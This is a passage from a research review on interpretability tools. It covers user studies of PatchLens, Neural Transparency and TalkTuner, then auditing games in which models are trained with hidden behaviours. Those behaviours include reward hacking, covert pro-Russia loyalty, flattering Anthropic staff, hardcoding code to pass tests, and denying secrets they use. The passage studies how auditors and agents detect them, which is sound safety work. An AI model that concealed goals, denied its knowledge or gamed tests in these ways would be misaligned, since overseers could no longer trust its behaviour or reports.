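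The participants also came from a narrow range of backgrounds. The students who tested SAEfarer worked in the same field as its makers. In the 2020 study, participants in the observation sessions came from an internal mailing list at one company, and most of the study's researchers worked at Microsoft. People who share the designers' background are likely to find a tool easier to understand than other users would, and they may judge it more kindly, particularly when its makers conduct the interview.

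An interview study at Northeastern University could broaden the evidence, at least among researchers. Its *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites interpretability specialists and researchers from other fields to discuss their experiences with mechanistic interpretability, including the difficulties they have and the projects they use it for. Each interview takes 15 to 30 minutes. Three of the four investigators also worked on PatchLens. No results appear to be public yet.

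No published study recruited people for their auditing experience or had participants search for an unknown fault and then decide whether a model was safe to release. The closest was a question in the 2020 survey about whether the income model was ready for release, and the answers were not encouraging. The SemanticLens participants knew the correct label for every image, which an auditor rarely would.

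## Controlled experiments with people outside machine learning

Three experiments with people outside machine learning assigned participants at random and had comparison groups, which the 2026 interviews with engineers lacked. One tested PatchLens, and the others each tested one of the two versions of Neural Transparency, which displays a chatbot's personality traits. A smaller, earlier study tested TalkTuner, which shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them.

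### The workshop behind PatchLens

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students worked through a programming notebook that applied the logit lens to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then explored a question of their own.

Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, and wrote a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and ended with "pilot". Several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this, and was right to hesitate after a single prompt.

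The students had little trouble asking questions, but they struggled to turn them into experiments. The logit lens works best when the next word is a single predictable token, which rules out most ordinary sentences as prompts. One student generated so many prompts that they could not read all the graphs. Ten of the thirteen students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to display logit lens results. Several wanted to test whether the model used the information the lens showed, so PatchLens also includes activation patching.

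The students who had been most confident beforehand left less confident that they could explain how a model produces text. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as more accurate self-assessment, because the same students were making competent observations. That seems plausible, but they couldn't check it because they collected surveys and field notes rather than test scores.

### Five challenges and a grid

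The workshop led Lincroft and colleagues to aim PatchLens at education instead of research. They identified five challenges in adapting research tools for novices and set a design goal for each:

| Challenge | Design goal |
|---|---|
| Activations have no readable form, and novices can't connect a heatmap to the model | Show activations as words, at their place in the model |
| Running a patch is only one part of an experiment | Guide people through experiments before they design their own |
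| A patch with no effect may inform a researcher but look like a broken tool to a novice | Check the guided prompts in advance, but let people enter their own at any time |
| A result doesn't show the limits of what it proves | Explain the limits next to the result |
| The model behaves differently from the chatbots people know | Use large models, and explain the remaining differences first |

In PatchLens, users also patch activations through the logit lens grid. When a user clicks on a cell, the grid highlights the cells that could have influenced it, which lie to the left (earlier layers) and above (earlier tokens), and dims the rest. To patch, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto a cell at the same layer in the other prompt's grid. A third grid then shows the patched run, with one colour for cells the patch changed and another for cells it couldn't reach. The words they drag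 stand for the activations, so users don't have to handle vectors or write code.

Ten philosophy graduate students then tried the first complete version for two hours. Nine of them rated it on the System Usability Scale, giving it an average of 51.9 out of 100, well below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. Some forgot the difference between the logit lens and patching after the instructor's introduction. Two lost confidence in the tool when a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. Lincroft and colleagues added a walkthrough and more explanations, and made PatchLens clean up stray spaces.

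Two students found the grid crowded, but Lincroft and colleagues kept it dense so that users could see a prediction develop across the layers. They also declined a request to allow patches at several locations at once, because this would make the idea harder to understand.

### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer is a website that runs GPT-2, a small, old language model, in the user's browser. It shows how text flows through the parts of a transformer, and users can change the input text and the settings for choosing the next token. Lincroft and colleagues chose it for comparison as the most widely used interactive tool for learning transformer architecture. They report that, in an evaluation by its makers, its users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had read blog posts or watched videos.

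Interactive teaching doesn't always work for language models. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which interactive pages improved people's understanding of three other topics, such as fairness. But scores on language models fell in every group, including the one with no tutorial.

For the new experiment, Lincroft and colleagues recruited adults with no formal background in AI through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. After exclusions, 32 people had used PatchLens with a guided tutorial and 29 had used Transformer Explainer. Everyone then answered thirteen multiple-choice questions. One question was about what it means when a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The correct answer was that the model generates the "99%" the same way as the rest of the sentence.

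| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

On the knowledge test, the difference was −1.22 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. This interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that either tool taught more. It also doesn't show that they taught equally well, because the whole interval would have to fit within a limit set for differences too small to matter. If that limit were one question, the interval would extend far beyond it on the side that favours Transformer Explainer. At the usual level of confidence, the result rules out a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question.

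The experiment was too small to be conclusive. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.2 questions, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of one question. Reliably detecting a one-question difference would take roughly 300 people.

Three other problems make the comparison hard to interpret. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI to begin with, although adjusting for this and another imbalance barely changed the result. There was no test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned. One question relied on the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer uses but the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. Lincroft and colleagues ran several such checks, and the Transformer Explainer group scored higher in all of them, though never conclusively.

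The PatchLens group scored lower than the other group but rated their own understanding slightly higher. When Lincroft and colleagues put the ratings and scores on the same scale, the PatchLens group's ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine learning objectives, and the other group's did on one. A self-rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular score, so this is only a hint of overconfidence, but it is a reason not to judge a teaching tool by how much people say they understand.

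### Writing prompts and finding it easier

The difference in prompt writing was much larger than any other difference in the experiment. PatchLens users wrote 78 distinct prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Both tools accept any text, but the logit lens needs a prompt before it can show anything. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running, and nine of its users never ran a prompt at all. The PatchLens tutorial also suggests that people try their own prompts. The result therefore shows that a design can get novices to experiment, but not that seeing a model's internals made them more curious.

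Their prompts often followed the tutorial. After a unit about patterns that contradict the facts, one person wrote that cats are made up of small mice and left the model to finish the equivalent sentence about dogs. Others reworked the landmark examples to use capital cities. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that novices need both permission to explore and a type of question they can reuse. This is consistent with the workshop, where students struggled most with designing experiments.

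PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand, a statistically significant difference. The lesson may have been less demanding because it explained things better or because it covered less. PatchLens teaches very little technical vocabulary, while the Transformer Explainer tutorial introduces embeddings, attention heads and weights. Almost half of the Transformer Explainer group mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge in their comments, compared with about a tenth of the PatchLens group.

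The PatchLens group had trouble with the controls more often. One person spent a long time dragging and dropping and doubted that it had ever worked. PatchLens scored 59.1 for usability, still below the benchmark of 68, which Transformer Explainer also missed. The PatchLens score was 7.2 points higher than in the pilot, but the pilot involved different people in a workshop with an instructor, so the redesign may not be the reason.

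### What researchers would miss

Several design choices in PatchLens that help novices would hinder researchers. The tool patches one layer and one position at a time for one pair of prompts, so running 96,000 patches would mean dragging 96,000 cells. The grid shows words, but a researcher might need the raw activations. PatchLens also cleans up stray spaces to prevent confusing output, but someone studying how a model handles spaces would need to keep them.

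The prechecked prompts are a subtler problem, because seeing only successes makes a mechanism look more general than it is. PatchLens explains each method's limits on screen, but Lincroft and colleagues concede that this version only partly conveys what a single patch can't establish.

PatchLens also uses the basic logit lens instead of the more accurate tuned lens. This was partly a practical choice, since someone has to fit a tuned lens to each model separately. The basic lens is also easier to explain to a novice, because the tuned lens adds a step that the model itself doesn't perform.

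### Predicting a chatbot's personality

PatchLens teaches people how language models work in general, but someone choosing or building a chatbot may care more about how that chatbot will behave. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) for an emotional support chatbot. Participants first predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out eight pairs of opposite traits, such as honest and sycophantic. About half then saw a circular chart of the traits, while the control group saw only definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the bot and revise the prompt.

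The chart uses the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For each trait, Karny and colleagues collected replies to prompts that required the trait or its opposite. They subtracted the average activation for the opposite from the average for the trait to get a direction v. The score for a new system prompt is s = (a·v)/‖v‖², where a is the activation at the prompt's last token. This measures how far the activation points in the direction of the trait. They rescaled the scores so that 1 was the strongest expression of the trait they could get from prompts designed to produce it.

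Participants' predictions differed significantly from these scores for eleven of the fifteen traits that could be analysed. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic and serious, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behaviour from its prompt.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the tool itself supplied the "correct" answers. Someone who rates a prompt 8 out of 10 for empathy may not mean 80% of the strongest score that a set of artificial prompts achieved, so a difference in scale could look like a misjudgement. Participants did better at telling chatbots apart. For all fifteen traits, those who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it. The tool's scores were also imperfect. When Karny and colleagues tested them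 on prompts written to express a trait at five levels, the intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy, but only 34% for hallucination.

### Higher trust without better design

People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they revised their prompts about as often as the control group (an average of 1.64 distinct prompts against 1.58), and their final chatbots scored similarly to the control group's on every trait. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

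They did report more trust in the chatbot after using it, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues say the chart significantly increased trust, but their other results make this doubtful. The change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437), so part of the gap may have existed from the start. Trust was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons that was significant. If the comparisons were independent and the chart had no effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such result. The questions were related, so the true chance is probably lower, but it is still a reason for caution.

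Even if the chart did raise trust, that would be a success only if the chatbots deserved it. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising them, and then received false information. This person had good reason to trust the chatbot less, so a chart that lowered their trust would have succeeded. Averaging trust across participants hides the difference between this case and one in which someone wrongly distrusts a good chatbot.

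Karny and colleagues argue that the chart built trust by showing people how the process works, without making them overconfident about predicting the results. But if people trust a chatbot more and can't predict it any better, they may just find the chart reassuring. This is a concern because the data scientists in 2020 accepted false charts. Huang and colleagues note that past explanation tools have affected people's trust and experience but have often done little to reduce over-reliance. A company that wanted people to trust its chatbot could therefore benefit from adding even an inaccurate chart.

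### Following a chatbot through a conversation

A chart of the system prompt can go out of date as soon as a conversation starts. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a version that updates after every message. This version uses a larger Llama model and six pairs of traits. A second panel shows how a trait has changed over the conversation, and after each message the interface flags the trait that changed the most.

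All 246 participants first chatted for ten minutes without a display. In a second session, 81 again had no display, 85 saw a fixed chart of the system prompt and 80 saw the updating version. Participants rated the chatbot's traits before and after each chat, and Karny and colleagues measured how far the ratings were from the activation scores. For the main result, they compared the final ratings with the average score over the whole conversation.

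Both displays brought people's ratings closer to the scores, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations compared with no display. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a random person with a display would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time. The updating version beat the fixed chart by 0.32 standard deviations. The updating version had no significant advantage when Karny and colleagues compared the ratings with the starting or final scores, but they had expected this because the task was to judge the whole conversation.

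As in the first study, accuracy was measured against the score on the display, so people who saw the display had information about the scores that the control group lacked. Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't just copy an answer, since they had to combine many readings into one judgement. That is true, but people who can see a thermometer will still be better at estimating its average reading, whether or not the thermometer is accurate.

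The first session gives another reason to question the scores. Without a display, people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. Karny and colleagues take this to mean that a chatbot's replies don't reveal its underlying behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the scores don't measure what people mean by words like "empathetic".

The chatbot's empathy score, on a scale from −1 to 1, matched one participant's impression but not another's. The first asked about retirement savings and found the chatbot robotic and uncaring, and the score fell from slightly positive to −0.65. The second asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating, but its score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues treat the second participant as badly calibrated for ignoring the displayed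 score, although they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. For someone who wants a supportive conversation, the participant's judgement may be more useful than the score.

Karny and colleagues found that the scores closely matched the intended trait levels of artificial system prompts, and three people who rated a sample of those prompts were within about one point out of ten on average. This supports the scores as a measure of what a prompt asks for, but doesn't show that they match what a person would see in a long conversation about making friends. Independent readers could rate the conversations without seeing the scores, which would show whether the display brings users' judgements closer to other people's as well as to the scores.

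In the second study, trust rose by 0.27 points in the control group but did not rise in the groups with a display. The control group's confidence in predicting the chatbot also rose, by 0.41 points. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays tempered overconfidence. They had presented higher trust as a benefit of the display in the first study, but here they present the absence of a rise as a benefit. Both interpretations could be right, since the chatbots and tasks were different, but neither study established how much trust the chatbots deserved.

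### TalkTuner

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, which shows users guesses about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that they can check for themselves. The guesses come from probes trained on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. They appear beside the chat with a confidence percentage and change as the conversation goes on. Users can also set an attribute, such as pinning their gender to "male", and ask for a new answer. The tool then steers the model's activations toward that value.

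Real users' conversations don't come with labels, so Chen and colleagues had language models write conversations for imaginary users. The probes were right at least 94% of the time on these conversations. With real people, they were right 78% of the time after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education. The probes were also less accurate for women than for men (58.6% against 70.4%, averaged over all turns), and some women found this frustrating.

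The study had 19 participants, most of them students or researchers with backgrounds in science or technology, so it provides little evidence about the general public. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat for one task, the display for another and the display with controls for the third. The study had no separate control group, and most of the findings come from interviews.

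Participants used the controls to see how the chatbot would answer other people, and nearly half found answers they considered biased. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status, the chatbot planned eight days instead. A woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that those settings didn't match who she was.

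Steering can exaggerate a bias, so someone would have to confirm these examples by comparing the chatbot's unsteered answers to people with high and low incomes. TalkTuner is still a good way to find possible biases to test, and the participants found types that Chen and colleagues hadn't anticipated.

Participants' trust in the chatbot both rose and fell. Ten people linked their trust to whether the chatbot had guessed their attributes correctly, and its biased answers often reduced trust. This is more encouraging than a general rise in trust, because people know their own age and gender and can tell when the display is wrong about them. But the chatbot can guess a user's attributes correctly and still give bad advice. One man noticed that the display had classified him as a woman, which explained why the chatbot was recommending dresses.

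The display also raised privacy concerns for seven participants, and five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them. Participants still wanted to see the guesses (6.11 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.00). One said that if the model was going to make these guesses anyway, it was better to be able to see and correct them.

### Knowledge, trust and behaviour

The four studies measured different things:

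| Study | Knowledge | Trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchLens | Questions about how language models work | Not measured in the experiment | Prompts people chose to run |
| Neural Transparency | Trait predictions made before seeing the chart | Ratings of the chatbot | Changes to the system prompt |
| Multi-turn version | Trait ratings compared with the tool's scores | Ratings of the chatbot | How often people said they checked the display |
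| TalkTuner | Not tested | Questionnaire and interviews | What people tried with the controls |

A good result in one column doesn't guarantee a good result in another. For example, Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails didn't stop people from following its wrong recommendations, but did make them ignore more of its correct ones. They also cite more positive research in which students were better at judging a model's responses after a two-hour workshop.

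People's trust can change even if they learn nothing, because they may also respond to a display's design or appreciate being shown the model's internals. A rating from 1 to 7 combines these reactions with their opinion of the chatbot's answers. TalkTuner's interviews could partly separate these influences because people explained their reasons.

Behaviour also depends on whether people have a reason to change anything. In the Neural Transparency experiment, both groups already rated their satisfaction with their chatbots at about 6 out of 7, and Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for the chart to matter. People who like their chatbot may see no reason to revise it, even if they understand the chart. People experimented eagerly with TalkTuner, which made changes easy to try and showed their effects immediately, but trying out settings doesn't show that they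 made better decisions.

None of the four studies measured how often people accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving participants a mix of correct and wrong answers, showing a display to half of them, and counting the mistakes in each group. An increase in trust would then be an improvement only if people accepted more of the correct answers without also accepting more of the wrong ones.

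## Auditing tests with hidden behaviours planted in advance

Researchers use auditing games to test how well auditors can find an unknown fault. One group trains a behaviour into a model, and a second group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, investigates the model and reports its findings. The first group can score the report because it knows the answer.

Suppose a team trains a copy of Llama to tell customers who write in Italian that the Colosseum is in Paris. Eighty auditors each investigate the copy, half of them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If 30 of the 40 with the SAE find the behaviour and only 15 of the others do, the SAE probably helped. An audit of a released model can't show what share of its faults the auditors found, because nobody knows how many it has.

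Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", after the animals that biologists experiment on. The main doubt about them is whether a planted behaviour is as hard to find as one that arises in ordinary training. Most auditing games also use only models with a planted behaviour, so they measure how often auditors miss one but not how often auditors report one that isn't there.

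### Human teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had four teams of people audit a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This shows that people can uncover an objective that a model doesn't reveal when asked. But four teams are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. Even if the teams were a random sample of skilled auditors, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. With so few teams, it is also hard to separate the effect of a team's tools from that of its skill.

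Adding more teams is difficult because no team can fairly play the same game again once it has learned the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. Investigator agents avoid these problems, since researchers can start hundreds of identical agents that don't know the answer.

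### Agents in place of human teams

In 2025, Anthropic built an investigator agent and had it play the game Marks and colleagues had designed. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a further check confirmed this.

A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and it often failed because it settled on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and added an outer loop to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, and ten would include at least one about 75% of the time. So if "many" means ten or more, the loop probably discarded or missed some correct answers, although the attempts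 may not have been independent.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. Outside auditors usually have neither, because companies mostly let them test only a model's inputs and outputs before release.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, though it took steps to avoid overfitting. The agent also lost track of long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't, so Anthropic doesn't draw confident conclusions about which tools would help human auditors.

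Another of Anthropic's agents searched for anything concerning and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many possibly concerning transcripts, which a person then had to review.

### Guessing a model's secret

A narrower kind of game tests one tool at a time. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of models, each with a secret that the model uses but denies knowing. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one answers as if it knows the user's gender. The auditor, a small language model, guesses the secret from one exchange and the output of one tool.

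On ordinary questions, the logit lens and SAEs both helped the auditor in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of output from the model before it had learned the secret. This mostly gave no improvement and sometimes misled the auditor, so the benefit came from information about the secret, not just from having more to read. The one exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

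The best tools were black-box. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and a related method revealed it more than 90% of the time in two of the three families. No tool worked well on the secret word. White-box tools helped less with direct questions, probably because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and then the secret may not be in its activations.

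Lists of words from the activations were more useful than descriptions of SAE features. That might not hold for other audits, because these secrets were a single word, a short instruction or one of two genders. Someone looking for a broad tendency, such as flattery, might learn more from a feature description.

Karvonen and colleagues later tested activation oracles on the same three families by asking one direct question for each secret. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For the encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three families. Asking direct questions took much less work than using the earlier methods, some of which chained up to four hand-tuned steps.

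These scores also need careful interpretation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can look accurate by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that. This is less of a concern for the secret word and the user's gender, because neither appears in the text. But the encoded instruction is in the prompt, so an oracle could in principle reconstruct and decode it without learning anything about the model's reasoning.

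In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent the oracle's description of how a model's activations had changed after training on bad advice, such as risky financial advice. The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, which means it identified the subject of the advice but not that anything was wrong with it. A more specialised white-box method scored the same, and both did slightly better than black-box methods.

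### How AuditBench works

The models in these games had only a handful of different secrets. AuditBench has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours. Some appear in almost every conversation, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment. Others appear only in particular situations:

- **Contextual Optimism:** the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.
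- **Secret Loyalty:** it slightly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.
- **Hardcode Test Cases:** when a programming problem is impossible, it writes code that only passes the tests and presents this as a full solution.
- **Anti-AI Regulation:** it is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation.

There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from documents describing the behaviour and two from example conversations. In each pair, one model resists confessing more strongly than the other.

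The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten predictions. The run counts as a success if a language model judges that any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, because nine of the predictions can be wrong. An auditor who sent a company ten suspicions with at most one correct would create a lot of unnecessary work.

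Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations. In the first, the agent could only chat with the model, which included setting its instructions and holding long conversations. The other twelve each added one tool:

- **Black-box tools:** prefilling, having the model write the user's next message, having it continue a plain text, and reading the results of Petri, an automated auditor that holds probing conversations with the model.
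- **Black-box tools with automatic prompts:** the first three of these again, but with a second language model writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time.
- **White-box tools:** SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

Sixteen runs for each pair of model and configuration make 56 × 13 × 16 = 11,648 investigations, far more than human teams could carry out.

### Which tools raised the success rate

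The best tool was text completion with automatic prompts:

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

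The same three techniques made no difference when the agent had to write its own prompts. The benefit therefore came from combining a technique with many varied prompts.

That makes the comparison with white-box tools less fair than it looks. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always returned results from the same 50 prompts, and the agent couldn't run them on its own prompts. AuditBench shows that its best black-box tools beat its white-box tools, but a white-box tool might do better with 100 new prompts chosen to follow up a suspicion, which nobody tested.

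Results also depended heavily on the class of model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Resistance to confessing | Average white-box tool, compared with chat alone | Text completion with automatic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same | Modest gain over chat |
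| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat |

On the easiest class, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. This gain is slightly smaller than the 7.1 points that would come from reliably finding one more of the class's 14 behaviours. On the hardest class, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone.

Honesty steering lowers the white-box average. On the easiest class it scored about 11 points below chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. Over all 56 models, those four averaged roughly 3 points above chat by the same calculation. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, each beating chat on eight of the 14 behaviours in the easiest class.

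Text completion's results differed even more between classes. It scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two classes that learned from documents, so its overall 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the two that learned from conversations. Text completion may suit the first group because it has a model continue a document, the format those models learned from. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which class best resembles a future model with a fault that wasn't planted, so an auditor shouldn't assume the 58% would apply to such a model.

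### When a sparse autoencoder helped

An SAE made a large difference in one case, a model from the easiest class that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE.

The SAE's list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. After seeing these, the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulation in AI but not in other fields. The evidence for this bias came from the black-box conversation. The features alone didn't prove it, since a model that strongly supported regulation might have activated them too.

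A difference between one and eight out of 16 is unlikely to be luck in a single comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from many. The model was also one of 12 that they had used to develop the tools and choose settings such as how strictly to filter the SAE's features. The result is still a fair illustration of how an SAE can help, but it may overstate how often one would help with an unfamiliar model. Across all models, SAEs provided little benefit.

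Other tools did even better on this model. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the black-box tools with automatic prompts did so in 15.

No white-box tool helped with Contextual Optimism. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies. This approach worked in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

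### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without having the agent investigate. In one test, they put all of a tool's output into one prompt and asked a language model for ten predictions. In another, they checked whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent much. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

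One problem is that agents leave useful tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without automatic prompts, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents with this version identified behaviours in only about 15% of runs, even when the version with automatic prompts reliably revealed those behaviours. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

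Noise can also mislead an agent. With honesty steering, the agent saw a steered and an unsteered reply to each question. The steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these faults. Petri's results caused a similar problem. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents that read Petri's results used their questions to test ideas from it, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never considered.

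Petri helped agents identify some behaviours but made others harder to find. Agents with its results identified a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. They identified a bias about animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. A tool that suggests some hypotheses can distract an auditor from others, and an overall success rate won't show which behaviours become harder to find.

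Finally, agents may see the evidence but not form the right hypothesis. For the model that wrote code only to pass tests, the SAE listed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was cheating on tests. The same could happen with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described one model as becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents interpreted this as flattery.

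Automatic prompts reduce the first of these problems because the agent no longer has to think of good inputs. Stricter filtering could reduce noise, but might also remove a weak signal that matters, as in the earlier example of the 1% filter. Neither would help an agent that reads "competitive programming" and doesn't think of cheating. An auditor who has seen programmers cheat on tests might make that connection immediately. A tool could perhaps help by listing several behaviours that would explain each feature.

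### Faults in the test models

Auditing games measure tools accurately only if the models are realistic apart from the planted behaviour. The models that resist confessing more strongly originally had an accidental fault that made them sometimes continue past the end of a reply and invent the user's next message. The worst model did this in 66.3% of test replies. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the affected models, which reduced the rate to 0.6%, and reran all their experiments.

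The main result hardly changed. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues had reported about 37% for chat alone and more than 50% for the best black-box tools. But the fault shows how easily a test model can acquire a second odd behaviour, which might distract an auditor or reveal something about the model's training.

Cywiński and colleagues had a related problem. In an early draft, their white-box tools looked unrealistically good because narrow training had left signs of the secret throughout the models' activations. The tools became less effective once the training data included many unrelated conversations.

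*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied how much such side effects matter. Among 19 models re-examined from an earlier collection, the logit lens revealed the planted quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool could therefore fail on a test model because training had damaged the model rather than because the tool was weak.

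They then built their own set of medical models with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. An agent running on Gemma 4 31B investigated 163 of these models. It started with ten biased answers, which made its task easier than the one in AuditBench. A language model scored its conclusions from 1 to 5.

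The benefit of white-box tools depended on the bias. All three tools, including SAEs and honesty steering, helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21. Black-box audits did best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). This is unsurprising, since an auditor who can read the bias there has little need for activations.

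However, the link between a model's condition and what the tools revealed wasn't consistent. Among models with the racial bias, the tools revealed more about those with better medical knowledge, but among models with the gender bias, they revealed less about those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. They also advise against adding unrelated conversations to the training data without a specific need, because this changed the style of their models' reasoning. This advice conflicts with the remedy that Cywiński and colleagues used, so the right training data probably depends on the behaviour.

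### Stronger agents

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a weak auditor by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the gap may narrow as agents improve. The best evidence on stronger agents comes from a different task. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were called `a` and `b`.

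Karvonen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predict whether a proposed change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or SAEs, but none of these tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictors. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either.

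The tools' outputs changed the agents' answers, sometimes for the better, but other outputs left out the relevant information or misled the agents. The outputs almost always described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely described one as causing the other. The autoencoder's descriptions did so explicitly for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

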